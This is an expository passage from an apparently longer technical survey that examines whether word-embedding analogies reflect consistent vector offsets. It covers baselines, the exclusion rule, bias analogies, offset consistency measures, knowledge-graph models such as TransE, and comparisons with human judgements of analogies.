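To measure how often neighbourhood alone produces correct answers, Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, answered the same Google questions with methods that leave out part of each question. One baseline ignores $a$ and returns the word closest to the sum of $a^*$ and $b$. Another ignores the first pair and returns the nearest neighbour of $b$. Linzen tested them on three sets of skip-gram embeddings, which differed in how many words on each side counted as context.

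| Context window | Full method | Ignoring $a$ | Using only $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 5 words | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 10 words | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The full method always did better, so the offset contributes something. However, a program that doesn't use the first pair still gets 43% of the full method's score with a ten-word window, but only 21% with a two-word window. The two-word embeddings therefore provide the most evidence of consistent offsets, even though ranking by overall analogy accuracy would put them last.

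Plurals are the extreme case. With the five-word window, the nearest neighbour of the singular noun was the correct answer 70% of the time. When Linzen subtracted the offset instead of adding it, which should lead away from the plural, 45% of the answers were still correct. A high score on plurals is therefore mostly evidence that nouns like *banana* and *bananas* are close together.

Linzen also reversed the questions. "Debug is to debugging as scream is to what?" becomes "debugging is to debug as screaming is to what?" This flips the sign of both offsets, so they are as parallel as before. If the test measured only how parallel they are, accuracy would stay the same, but it fell by 0.11 on average. For the capitals of well-known countries it fell from 0.90 to 0.53, and for American cities and states from 0.69 to 0.17. The second drop is partly due to the relation itself, since Chicago is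 in one state but Illinois has many cities. Across all the categories, though, the change in accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the change in the baseline that uses only $b$. Much of the difference between the two directions thus comes from how many other words lie close to each word.

### What happens without the exclusion rule

Excluding $a$, $a^*$ and $b$ from the search usually changes the answer, though it can seem harmless because a person solving the analogy wouldn't answer with a word from the question either. When Linzen left the three words in, the nearest word to the target was $b$ in 93% of cases and $a^*$ in another 5%. In the invented example with *king* at (3, 6), *queen* would have been the nearest word even with the input words allowed, but this is rare in real embeddings.

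Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, repeated the experiment on BATS, which has about 98,000 questions covering 40 relations, and again the usual answer was $b$. They also found that accuracy under the normal rule is lower when the expected word is further from $b$. They concluded that the offset is typically so small that adding it barely moves the point.

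Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, disagree with that explanation. They found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. This is compatible with the words being similar: two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 are a distance of 1 apart. The problem is the direction of the offsets. Write $o_a$ for the offset from $a$ to $a^*$, and $o_b$ for the offset from $b$ to $b^*$. With vectors of length 1, the expected word $b^*$ beats $b$ only if

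$$o_a \cdot o_b > 1 - \cos(v_b, v_{b^*}).$$

In other words, the offsets have to be similar enough to make up for the distance between $b$ and $b^*$. If the two offsets are equally long, we can simplify this further. The squared length of each is $2 - 2\cos(v_b, v_{b^*})$, so the condition becomes

$$\cos(o_a, o_b) > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

For the expected word to rank above $b$, the two offsets have to point within 60 degrees of each other (a cosine above 0.5), however close together the words are. In the word2vec embeddings that Fournier and colleagues examined, the average cosine between offsets in the same relation ranged from 0.03 to 0.30, depending on the type of relation, so most pairs fall well short and $b$ ranks first. Excluding $b$ removes this requirement. The expected word then only has to rank above the rest of the vocabulary, and it often does because it is a close neighbour of $b$.

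The rule can also rule out correct answers. Rogers and colleagues give the example "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" The right answer is *white*, but the program isn't allowed to return it because it is an input word. This may be why word2vec's score on encyclopaedic questions, such as those about colours and capitals, rose slightly, from 19.8% to 20.3%, when Fournier and colleagues allowed input words as answers. But its score on inflections, such as plurals and verb forms, fell from 68.6% to 9.9%.

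### "Man is to doctor as woman is to ..."

The exclusion rule matters outside linguistics because people have used analogies as evidence of social bias. A well-known claim is that word embeddings complete "man is to doctor as woman is to ..." with *nurse*. In *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020) changed the standard software so that it could return the input words, then tested such analogies on the embeddings Google had trained on news text.

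| Question | Input words excluded | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to ... | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to ... | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to ... | homemaker | computer programmer |

The usual rule excludes input words, so the program can't answer "woman is to doctor", and its failure to do so isn't evidence of bias. The answer *doctor* in the last column isn't evidence that the embeddings are free of bias either, because an input word tends to rank first whatever the question is about. Allowing the input words reduced accuracy on Google's factual questions from 0.71 to 0.21.

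Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases, but they object to measuring them with analogies, partly because the results depend so much on the researcher's choices. They tried another method to find a word whose offset from *doctor* is parallel to the offset from *man* to *woman* and no longer than a set limit. The answer was *doctors*, *nurse*, *midwife*, *gynecologist* or *woman*, depending on the limit and the size of the vocabulary. They also describe a bias study in which Manzini and colleagues accidentally asked every question the wrong way round in the first version. Manzini and colleagues still found biased answers to report because they chose them from a list of top candidates.

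### Measuring the direction of offsets

*Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a correct answer such as *queen* shows only that the word is the nearest eligible one to the sum, not how well the sum represents it. To find out whether offsets are regular, we have to compare the offsets themselves.

An obvious way to do this is to drop similarity from the test and keep only direction. Levy and Goldberg searched for the word $x$ that maximises

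$$\cos(v_x - v_b,\; v_{a^*} - v_a).$$

Accuracy on Google's questions fell from 62.7% to 14.5%. More recent embeddings show the same pattern. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on BATS, with the input words excluded. Accuracy fell from 32% to 12% for word2vec, from 35% to 15% for GloVe, and from 41% to 23% for ADA-002, an OpenAI embedding model.

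These low scores don't prove that offsets point in unrelated directions. A search by direction alone accepts candidates at any distance from $b$, so for *king* it may find a word that is female but has nothing to do with royalty. Levy and Goldberg also used a test that supplies a short list of related word pairs to rank. On that test, direction alone scored 44.8%, compared with 38.5% for the usual formula.

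Rogers and colleagues show more directly how much offsets vary. They asked for the word that is to *marry* as *reacquire* is to *acquire*, then replaced *acquire* and *reacquire* with other verbs and their *re-* forms. If the offsets were equal, the answer would always be *remarry*. Of the ten pairs they list, only *apply* and *reapply* produced it. *Tell* and *retell* gave *betrothed*, *appear* and *reappear* gave *marries*, and *adjust* and *readjust* gave *marrying*. The misses were often narrow. With *tell* and *retell*, *betrothed* had a cosine of 0.51 with the target, compared with 0.49 for *remarry*.

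### Offset concentration and pairing consistency

Fournier and colleagues argue that we need a baseline to judge whether offsets are similar enough to call regular, because even wrongly matched pairs can have similar offsets. If the names of countries lie in one region of the space and the names of capitals in another, the offset from any country to any capital will point in roughly the same direction, whether it joins France to Paris or France to Beijing.

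In an invented example, *France* is at (0, 0), *China* at (0, 3), *Paris* at (4, 0) and *Beijing* at (4, 3). The offset from each country to its capital is (4, 0), so the cosine between the two offsets is 1. Swapping the capitals gives offsets of (4, 3) and (4, −3), with a cosine of 0.28. If the capitals are ten times further away, at (40, 0) and (40, 3), the cosine for the swapped pairs rises to 0.99, although the pairs are still wrong.

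Fournier and colleagues therefore use two measures. The offset concentration score (OCS) is the average cosine between the offsets of all $N$ pairs in a relation:

$$\mathrm{OCS} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(o_i, o_j).$$

The average cosine between a relation's offsets is 1 if they all point in the same direction, and about 0 for pairs of random words. The pairing consistency score (PCS) measures whether correct pairs have more similar offsets than incorrect ones. To calculate it, researchers keep the first words of a relation in place, shuffle the second words so that each gets the wrong partner, and compute the cosines between the new offsets. The PCS is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine from the correct pairs is higher than one from the shuffled pairs, averaged over 50 shuffles. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every cosine from the correct pairs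 is higher than every cosine from the shuffled pairs.

For the word2vec embeddings trained on Google News, the results on BATS were as follows.

| Type of relation | Example | OCS, correct pairs | OCS, shuffled pairs | PCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | student, students | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivational | bake, baker | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopaedic | Athens, Greece | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
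| Lexicographic | sofa, couch | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

All four types score above chance, so the regularity is real. It is strong for inflections, where the correct pairs have the higher cosine in about 85 out of 100 comparisons, but for encyclopaedic relations the figure is only about 56. Giving the words in encyclopaedic pairs the wrong partners only lowers the OCS from 0.198 to 0.170, so most of what their offsets share is the move from one class of words to another. When Fournier and colleagues joined the first words of one relation to the second words of a different one, the OCS for encyclopaedic relations was even higher, at 0.260.

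The ordinary analogy test does not show this. Word2vec answered 19.8% of encyclopaedic questions correctly and 15.8% of derivational ones, although its PCS was lower for encyclopaedic relations. The test can also rank embeddings wrongly. Numberbatch, a set of embeddings that draws on a database of general knowledge as well as text, answered 36.0% of the inflectional questions correctly, compared with 68.6% for word2vec, but its PCS for these relations was higher than word2vec's, at 0.924.

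Pairing consistency isn't completely independent of similarity within pairs, as we can see by splitting each vector into the average of its class and whatever is particular to the word. Let $m_1$ be the average country vector, $m_2$ the average capital vector, and $d$ the part that belongs to the individual word. Then

$$v_{\text{Paris}} - v_{\text{France}} = (m_2 - m_1) + (d_{\text{Paris}} - d_{\text{France}}).$$

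The first bracket is the same for every pair, correct or shuffled. The second is small if Paris differs from other capitals in the same way as France differs from other countries, for example by occurring near French names. It is large for a shuffled pair such as France and Beijing. A high PCS therefore requires both a shared step between the classes and partners that are otherwise alike. Fournier and colleagues found higher scores for the types of relation whose words are closer together. Requiring partners to be alike is reasonable, because if being a capital is the main difference between *Paris* and *France*, the two words should otherwise be similar. But it means that a high PCS doesn't show that the shared step belongs to one particular relation.

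### Why plots of offsets look so regular

People often plot offsets in two dimensions, with a line from each country to its capital, and the lines are usually close to parallel. Fournier and colleagues warn that such plots are misleading. If we take any two offsets in a 300-dimensional space and remove the direction in which they differ, they become identical. For 30 offsets from unrelated pairs, we have to remove 29 directions. As long as no offset is a linear combination of the others, this leaves 271 dimensions in which all 30 are identical. We can then choose a plane in which the 30 unrelated pairs form parallel lines of equal length.

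Two-dimensional plots of word embeddings usually use principal component analysis, which finds the two directions along which the plotted words vary most. If half the words are countries and half are capitals, one of these directions is likely to separate the two groups. The lines joining countries to their capitals then all run from one side of the plot to the other and look parallel, but they would look much the same if we paired the countries with the wrong capitals. Such a plot can show that the offsets point in similar directions (offset concentration), but it is poor evidence that correct pairs have more similar offsets than mismatched pairs (pairing consistency).

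### Re-tests since 2023

*Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (Ri, Lee and Verma, 2023) reports PCS values on BATS of 0.675 for skip-gram and 0.667 for GloVe, both trained on Wikipedia text from March 2023. These values are close to the 0.657 average of the word2vec scores in the table above, so the measured regularity doesn't depend on one particular set of vectors.

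Ri and colleagues also compared the context shifts of the two pairs in each analogy to find what distinguishes the analogies that work. They selected 984 analogies in which the shifts were nearly proportional, with a cosine of at least 0.9. In 210 of these, the shifts were also about the same size, and the full parallelogram led to the expected word 65% of the time, compared with 27% for BATS analogies overall. In the other 774, one shift was larger than the other, and a search by direction alone found the expected word 80% of the time. Direction is thus a good guide when the context shifts match, but because these analogies were selected for their matching shifts, they provide little evidence of how often shifts match in general.

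Large language models add a further complication, because the vector for a word also represents its spelling, grammar and position in the sentence. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested sums such as *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* on the internal vectors of Meta's Llama-2-7b. The nearest word was correct 47% of the time. Accuracy rose to 80% when they first transformed the vectors to bring out word meanings, using the weights of components that copy those meanings. They searched only among the words in each task, which is much easier than searching a whole vocabulary. The comparison still shows that unrelated information can hide a regular offset.

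*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) returned to Linzen's question of how much the offset adds to plain similarity. The study took people's completions of 846 analogies from a 2020 study by Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, had six language models complete the same analogies, and checked how highly GloVe ranked all these answers among 2.2 million words. Similarity to the third word alone gave a better average rank than the parallelogram for both people's and models' answers. For people's answers, the difference was about 27,000 positions. But 1% of the people's answers, which the parallelogram ranked extremely low, account for half of its mean rank. The parallelogram did better near the top of the list, where it found more of the people's answers up to about the 33rd candidate and more of the models' answers up to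 about the 80th. How parallel the offsets were also helped predict which answers people rated as better analogies. The offset therefore helps to pick out the right answer from the words near the third word, although similarity explains why the answer is among them.

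## Which relations can a constant offset represent?

A constant offset can represent a relation exactly only if each word has a single partner and the relation holds in just one direction. Capital-of meets both conditions. The relation between *animal* and its species fails the first because *animal* has many partners, and synonymy fails the second because it holds in both directions. But meeting both conditions isn't enough. In 2016, word embeddings solved most analogies about capitals but almost none about animals and their young, although *cat* and *kitten* seem as regular a pair as *Greece* and *Athens*.

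### What equal offsets would imply

Suppose every pair $(x, y)$ in a relation had exactly the same offset $r$, so that $v_y = v_x + r$. In a one-to-many relation, one word has several correct partners. The partners of *animal* include *owl* and *trout*, so

$$v_{\text{owl}} = v_{\text{animal}} + r = v_{\text{trout}}.$$

The two words would have the same vector, and so would every other species. *Knowledge Representation Learning* (2018) gives the example of the United States and its presidents. Barack Obama and George W. Bush would get the same vector, although they differ in many ways. The problem also arises when several words are paired with the same word. People speak Spanish in both Peru and Bolivia, so both countries would have the vector $v_{\text{Spanish}} - r$.

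In a many-to-many relation, a constant offset also produces false facts. The official languages of Switzerland include German, French and Italian, so adding $r$ to *Switzerland* would have to place all three at the same point. German is also an official language of Austria, so adding $r$ to *Austria* would lead to that point too, making French and Italian official languages of Austria. *Toward Understanding The Effect Of Loss function* (2019) lists this among six known limits of models that represent relations as offsets.

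A symmetric relation holds in both directions. If *couch* is a synonym of *sofa*, then *sofa* is a synonym of *couch*, and a constant offset would require

$$v_{\text{couch}} = v_{\text{sofa}} + r \quad\text{and}\quad v_{\text{sofa}} = v_{\text{couch}} + r.$$

Adding the two equations gives $2r = 0$. The offset is therefore zero, and the two words have the same vector.

Real offsets are never exactly equal, but similar limits apply to approximate ones. For two partners of *animal*,

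$$(v_{\text{owl}} - v_{\text{animal}}) - (v_{\text{trout}} - v_{\text{animal}}) = v_{\text{owl}} - v_{\text{trout}}.$$

The two offsets differ by the difference between the vectors for *owl* and *trout*, so they can be nearly equal only if those vectors are close together. For synonyms such as *couch* and *sofa*, swapping the two words reverses the sign of the offset. If a list orders each pair of synonyms arbitrarily, the signs are also arbitrary, and the average offset tends towards zero.

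### TransE, a model built on constant offsets

*Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier et al., 2013) introduced TransE, a method for learning embeddings of knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as triples, such as (France, capital, Paris). Word embeddings can have a different offset for every pair of words, but TransE has to use a single offset for each relation. It learns one vector for each entity and one for each relation, and tries to make $h + r \approx t$ for every true triple $(h, r, t)$.

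For each true triple, the program makes a false one by replacing either the first or the second entity with a random one. It then adjusts the vectors to reduce

$$\left[\gamma + d(h + r,\, t) - d(h' + r,\, t')\right]_+,$$

where $d$ is a distance, $h'$ and $t'$ belong to the false triple, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The penalty disappears once the true triple fits better than the false one by a margin of $\gamma$. The program also keeps every entity vector at length 1, since it could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making the vectors longer.

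Hierarchies were the main motivation for Bordes and colleagues, and word2vec's offset for capital-of was a secondary one. In a family tree drawn on paper, the step from parent to child always goes down one level. Siblings sit side by side, and keeping them close together gets around the one-to-many problem.

To test TransE, they hid one entity in each test triple and had the program rank every entity in the database as a replacement. The score, Hits@10, is the percentage of cases in which the correct entity was among the top ten, after removing any other answers known to be true. On FB15k, a set of facts about 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations, TransE scored 47.1%. The same model with every offset fixed at zero scored 6.3%, so the offsets clearly matter. But the score depended heavily on how many partners the hidden entity was competing with:

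| Type of relation | Hits@10, first entity hidden | Hits@10, second entity hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 43.7% | 43.7% |
| One-to-many | 65.7% | 19.7% |
| Many-to-one | 18.2% | 66.7% |
| Many-to-many | 47.2% | 50.0% |

TransE did worst when it had to pick out one of many partners, as the algebra suggests. The constant offset isn't the only reason, because another model that uses two matrices for each relation instead of a vector did even worse in these two cases, at 14.6% and 17.2%.

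FB15k also suits TransE because many of its test triples have a counterpart in the training data that links the same two entities in reverse order. *Combining Two And Three-Way Embeddings Models for Link Prediction in Knowledge Bases* (2015) reports that this is true of 45,817 of the 59,071 test triples. Offsets handle such cases easily, because if $r$ leads from a film to its director, $-r$ leads from the director to the film. In the paper's experiments, TransE scored 76.6% on test triples with a counterpart and 53.7% on the rest.

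Later models relaxed the rule. For example, *Knowlege Graph Embedding by Flexible Translation* (2015) proposes that $h + r$ only needs to point in the same direction as $t$, at any length. Obama and Bush could then have different vectors, but they would still lie on one line from the origin. This wouldn't help with word embeddings, because cosine similarity ignores length.

### Similarity, relatedness and context shift

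*Interpreting Knowledge Graph Relation Representation from Word Embeddings* (Allen, Balažević and Hospedales, 2019) classifies relations by how the context words change from the first word of a pair to the second, rather than by how many partners each word has. The number of partners doesn't explain why some one-to-one relations have a constant offset and others don't.

| Type | What happens to the context words | Example | Offsets |
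|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | They stay nearly the same | sofa, couch | Close to zero |
| Relatedness | Some stay the same, and the rest can change in any way | milk, cheese | No common direction |
| Context shift | They change in the same way in every pair | man, king | Nearly equal |
| Generalised context shift | They change, but the new or lost contexts can come from a whole set | a thing and anything bigger | Partly alike |

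Going from *man* to *king* is a context shift because it adds the contexts of *royal*, and going from *woman* to *queen* adds the same ones. Going from *king* to *man* removes them. The shift must be the same in every pair, but it doesn't have to match the contexts of any particular word.

Some analogies that make sense to people have no such shift. "Car is to engine as bus is to seats" is reasonable, since engines and seats are both parts of vehicles. But the words that distinguish *engine* from *car* might include *cylinder* and *fuel*, while those that distinguish *seats* from *bus* might include *row* and *leather*. There is no reason for the two pairs' offsets to match, even though both pairs have the part-of relation.

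Subtraction is particularly bad at capturing relatedness. In an invented example, *milk* is (4, 3, 0) and *cheese* is (4, 0, 3), where the first number stands for dairy contexts. The offset is (0, −3, 3), so subtraction has removed the dairy value that makes the two words related. To detect relatedness, a program has to compare the part the vectors share and ignore the rest, which requires multiplication.

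MuRE, a model from *Multi-relational Poincaré Graph Embeddings* (2019), combines multiplication with an offset. It scores a triple as

$$-\|R\,h + r - t\|^2 + b_h + b_t.$$

The diagonal matrix $R$ multiplies each number in the first entity's vector by its own factor, and the biases $b_h$ and $b_t$ raise or lower all of an entity's scores. The factors remove some of the limits derived above. If the factor for a dimension is 0, Peru and Bolivia can differ in that dimension and both still lead to Spanish. With factors of −1, a symmetric relation no longer needs a zero offset, because $t = -h + r$ implies $h = -t + r$. One-to-many relations remain a problem, since $R\,h + r$ is a single point for each $h$.

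Allen and colleagues compared these models on WN18RR, a set of WordNet relations between 40,943 entities. They also tested a version of MuRE with every factor fixed at 1, leaving only an offset and biases. They treated specialisation, in which one word mostly adds contexts to the other, as a separate type of relation. The table gives Hits@10 as a fraction for some of the relations.

| Type | Relation and example | TransE | MuRE, factors fixed | MuRE |
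|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | Related form: lodge, accommodation | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Relatedness | See also: clean, tidy | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Specialisation | Instance of: Leipzig, urban center | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Specialisation | Kind of: land reform, reform | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Context shift | Topic: quark, physics | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Context shift | Part: aircraft, cabin | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
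| | All ten relations tested | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

TransE did best on relatedness, even though relatedness has no constant offset. The lengths of the learned offsets suggest that the model places related words near each other, so it needs only a short offset between them. In the version of MuRE with fixed factors, $r$ had a length of 0.45 to 0.97 for the three relations based on relatedness, compared with 1.53 to 3.18 for the other seven. The evidence from TransE itself is weaker because the two ranges overlap.

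The table also makes constant offsets look worse than they are. MuRE outscores TransE by 0.19, and still outscores it by 0.14 when MuRE's factors are fixed. That 0.14 must come from the biases and a different training method, so the factors add only 0.05. They matter more when the models classify triples as true or false. Allen and colleagues checked a sample of triples that the models classified as true but the database didn't list. They estimated that about 31% were correct for the version with fixed factors and about 73% for full MuRE.

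No model did well on the "kind of" relation, although it makes up 40% of the data. Allen and colleagues suggest that the cause is its long chains, such as *owl*, *bird*, *animal*, *organism*. This fits Nava and Wyart's theory, in which the offsets from *bird* to *animal* and from *flower* to *plant* are almost perpendicular.

### Results by category on BATS

Knowledge-graph models learn from labelled facts. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduces BATS, a test we can use to see which relations have a constant offset in embeddings learned from ordinary text. BATS was designed to cover more kinds of relation than Google's older test, in which more than half of the questions about meaning are about countries and their capitals. It has 50 word pairs for each relation, and its relations are divided equally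 between inflection, derivation (forming new words with prefixes and suffixes), word meaning and encyclopaedic facts. GloVe's accuracy was 80.4% on the Google test and 28.5% on BATS.

The next table combines results from *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016) and *Word Embeddings Revisited* (Freestone and Karmaker Santu, 2024). *Word Embeddings Revisited* tested embedding models from Google (PaLM Gecko) and OpenAI (ADA-002). All the scores are for the usual analogy test, and all the models are now old.

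| Category | Example | GloVe, 2016 | Skip-gram, 2016 | PaLM Gecko, 2024 | ADA-002, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | student, students | 59.9% | 61.0% | 74.3% | 76.1% |
| Derivation | able, unable | 10.2% | 11.2% | 60.9% | 67.7% |
| Encyclopaedic facts | Athens, Greece | 31.5% | 26.5% | 11.8% | 11.5% |
| Word meaning | sofa, couch | 10.9% | 9.1% | 12.2% | 9.7% |

Scores on derivational relations were much higher in the later study, probably because its models split words into pieces and so can use prefixes and suffixes. Scores on word-meaning relations hardly changed. Those on encyclopaedic facts appear to have fallen, but this is harder to interpret because the two studies searched different vocabularies.

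A single pair is a noisy example of a relation. *Queen*, for instance, is also the name of a band. Drozd and colleagues therefore averaged the offsets of all available pairs in a relation and added the average to the third word's vector. If a relation had a constant offset hidden by noise, averaging should reveal it. With skip-gram, this raised accuracy from 61.0% to 69.8% for inflection and from 26.5% to 34.6% for encyclopaedic facts. For relations of word meaning, accuracy rose only from 9.1% to 9.6%, which suggests that most of these relations have no useful constant offset.

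Accuracy varies widely between relations in the same category. Gladkova and colleagues tested each relation on embeddings made by compressing a PMI table to 1,000 dimensions. With a window of three words, accuracy was 77% for capitals and 71% for regular plurals, but 16% for exact synonyms, 3% for parts such as *car* and *engine*, 2% for animals and their young, and 0% for animals and their shelters, such as *fox* and *den*. BATS accepts several answers where more than one is correct, such as both *mammal* and *canine* for *dog*, so a strict answer key doesn't fully explain the low scores.

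Two of the scores don't match what the algebra suggests. Opposites such as *up* and *down* are symmetric, yet accuracy was 33%, probably because the two words are already close together. The relation between an adult animal and its young, such as *cat* and *kitten*, should suit a constant offset, but accuracy was only 2%, possibly because the difference between the two words' contexts varies by species. Similarity to the third word in the analogy also causes errors. When Gladkova and colleagues asked for the word that is to *potato* as *red* is to *cherry*, a typical answer was *potatoes* instead of *brown*.

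### How well the parallelogram model fits human judgements

Analogy scores depend on an answer key, so psychologists have also compared offsets with people's judgements. Chen and colleagues recruited 823 people online and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how similar the relations in two word pairs were. They excluded 158 people who failed attention checks. The word pairs covered ten relations, with 4,350 comparisons between pairs in the same relation and 1,850 between pairs in different relations.

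Chen and colleagues then checked whether people gave higher ratings to pairs with more similar offsets. The cosine between offsets predicted ratings best for people and their tools, such as *soldier* and *gun*. It failed completely for synonyms, for contrasts such as *old* and *young*, and for things paired with a quality they lack, such as *fire* and *cold*. The failures on synonyms and contrasts are expected from the algebra, because both relations are symmetric. Euclidean distance worked better than cosine for contrasts and missing qualities, and very well for places and times, such as *library* and *book*. No single measure worked for every relation.

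*Parallelograms revisited*, a longer article by Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, added an experiment in which people completed analogies themselves. When the parallelogram method and plain similarity to the third word ranked an answer differently, similarity ranked it higher 57% of the time with GloVe and 54% of the time with word2vec.

Peterson and colleagues also tested two properties that any fixed measure of distance between offsets must have. One is that the distance between two offsets is the same in both directions, so the order in which people see two word pairs shouldn't affect their ratings. About 50 people rated each of 500 comparisons in each order. The ratings differed significantly for 75 of them, compared with 25 expected by chance. The average rating was 4.76 when people saw *angry* and *smile* before *exhausted* and *run*, but 2.36 in the opposite order. In the first order,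 people may think that an angry person doesn't want to smile and an exhausted person doesn't want to run. In the second, they may think that running makes a person exhausted, which has no parallel in smiling and anger.

The other property is the triangle inequality: if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be very far from C. Peterson and colleagues converted ratings to similarities $s$ between 0 and 1 and assumed that similarity falls exponentially with distance, which turns the inequality into

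$$s(A, C) \ge s(A, B)\; s(B, C).$$

If people rate two of the analogies at 5.8, each similarity is 0.8, so the third should be at least 0.64, which corresponds to a rating of 4.84. Seventy-one people rated analogies made from 12 sets of three word pairs, such as (*nurse*, *patient*), (*mother*, *baby*) and (*frog*, *tadpole*). Nurses and mothers both provide care, and babies and tadpoles are both young, but a nurse is not to a patient as a frog is to a tadpole. Nine of the 12 sets clearly violated the inequality. Peterson and colleagues chose the sets because they expected this, so the result doesn't show how common violations are. They conclude that the parallelogram model can't explain how people form even simple analogies, but they don't rule out a version in which the vectors change with context.

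Griffiths also co-authored the 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues, which defends the model. They examine whether the earlier results reflect a bad theory or just people's difficulty coming up with good analogies. The six language models answered each question 40 times. For the questions drawn from 20 named relations, 390 people then rated how well these answers and the earlier human ones preserved the relation.

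Raters slightly preferred the language models' answers to people's. The largest advantage, for GPT-5-mini, was 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and one of the six models had no significant advantage. Liu and colleagues found that the advantage was larger on questions where the models' answers gave offsets closer to parallel in GloVe (standardised coefficient 0.205). It was slightly smaller where the models' answers were more similar to the third word. The advantage disappeared when they compared only the most common human answer with the most common model answer, because people had given many more weak answers. Even in that comparison, answers with offsets closer to parallel tended to get higher ratings.

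Liu and colleagues also trained a transformation of GloVe on 123,454 analogies to make the parallelograms more exact. The parallelogram's top answer then matched 9.8% of human answers, up from 4.8%, and the parallelogram's correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.16 to 0.24. They conclude that the parallelogram describes what makes an analogy good, even if neither people nor language models use it to produce one.

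This is a narrower claim than the one Peterson and colleagues rejected, and the evidence for it is modest. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in ratings. The experiments compare different answers to the same question, so they show that parallel offsets help separate better answers from worse ones. They don't explain why the order of two word pairs changes people's ratings, or how mother:baby can match both nurse:patient and frog:tadpole.

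## Can a program name the relation from the offset alone?

A program can usually name the relation behind an offset if it chooses from a short list that always includes the correct one. It does much worse if it also has to recognise pairs that have none of the listed relations. It succeeds partly by learning that certain words, such as *animal*, are typical of a relation, rather than by comparing the two words. Subtraction also discards information it would need to tell some unrelated pairs from related ones.

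### Grouping offsets without labels

If an offset identifies a relation, a program that groups offsets by similarity should produce one group for each relation, even without being told which relations exist. Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, using 12,458 word pairs covering 15 relations. The relations included inflections (*know*, *knew*), word formation (*vote*, *revote*) and relations of meaning, such as parts (*airplane*, *cockpit*). They assumed that each pair has only one relation and left out synonymy because it has no fixed direction.

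One study grouped the offsets with spectral clustering, which links similar offsets into a network and then cuts the network into a chosen number of groups. It scored the groups with the V-measure, which is 1 if every group contains only one relation and every relation falls into only one group. Offsets from word2vec scored about 0.36, those from GloVe about 0.31, and those from two older sets of embeddings about 0.21.

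The overall score hides a large difference between relations. For each relation, Vylomova and colleagues calculated how widely its pairs were scattered, using the normalised entropy

$$\frac{-\sum_k p_k \log p_k}{\log n},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the relation's pairs in group $k$, and $n$ is the number of pairs. The value is 0 if all the pairs are in one group and 1 if every pair is in a group of its own. The results for word2vec were as follows.

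| Type of relation | Example | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Inflections (four relations) | know, knew | 0.05 to 0.09 |
| Collective nouns | army, ants | 0.21 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | approve, approval | 0.31 |
| Verbs with *re-* | vote, revote | 0.32 |
| Relations of meaning (seven relations) | airplane, cockpit | 0.40 to 0.49 |

The misplaced pairs show that a word's other uses also affect the offset. *Study* and *studies* can be nouns or verbs, so the pair ended up among pairs that link a verb to a noun instead of with the other verb forms. The past-tense group contained (*utensil*, *saw*), because *saw* is usually the past tense of *see*.

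Offsets also depend on topic. Part-whole pairs split into separate groups for vehicles, weapons and dwellings, so the offset from *airplane* to *cockpit* is more like those of other vehicle parts than those of parts in general. Language models show a similar pattern. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Proietti and Lenci found a part-whole direction in the embeddings of Llama-2-7b only within certain categories, such as vehicles and mammals.

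Sometimes the meaning of one word affects how pairs are grouped more than the relation between the words does. Most of the collective nouns in the data refer to animals, as in (*army*, *ants*), and they ended up in a large mixed group with pairs such as (*antibiotics*, *bacteria*). The second word in both pairs is a living thing, even though antibiotics are not a group of bacteria.

Later results depend heavily on which pairs the researchers used. In *Lexical Relation Mining in Neural Word Embeddings*, Jadhav, Amir and Pardos (2020) grouped word2vec offsets with k-means, which assigns each offset to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. The V-measure was 0.82 for 207 pairs from Google's analogy test, but 0.38 for 1,512 of the pairs that Vylomova and colleagues had collected. Most relations in Google's test are grammatical or involve countries and cities, so a high score there is weak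 evidence that the method can identify part-whole or cause-effect relations.

### Choosing from a list of relations

A program can do better if it learns from labelled examples. Vylomova and colleagues trained a linear classifier on nine of their relations. For each relation, the classifier gives every number in the offset a weight. The test was closed-world, so every pair had one of the nine relations.

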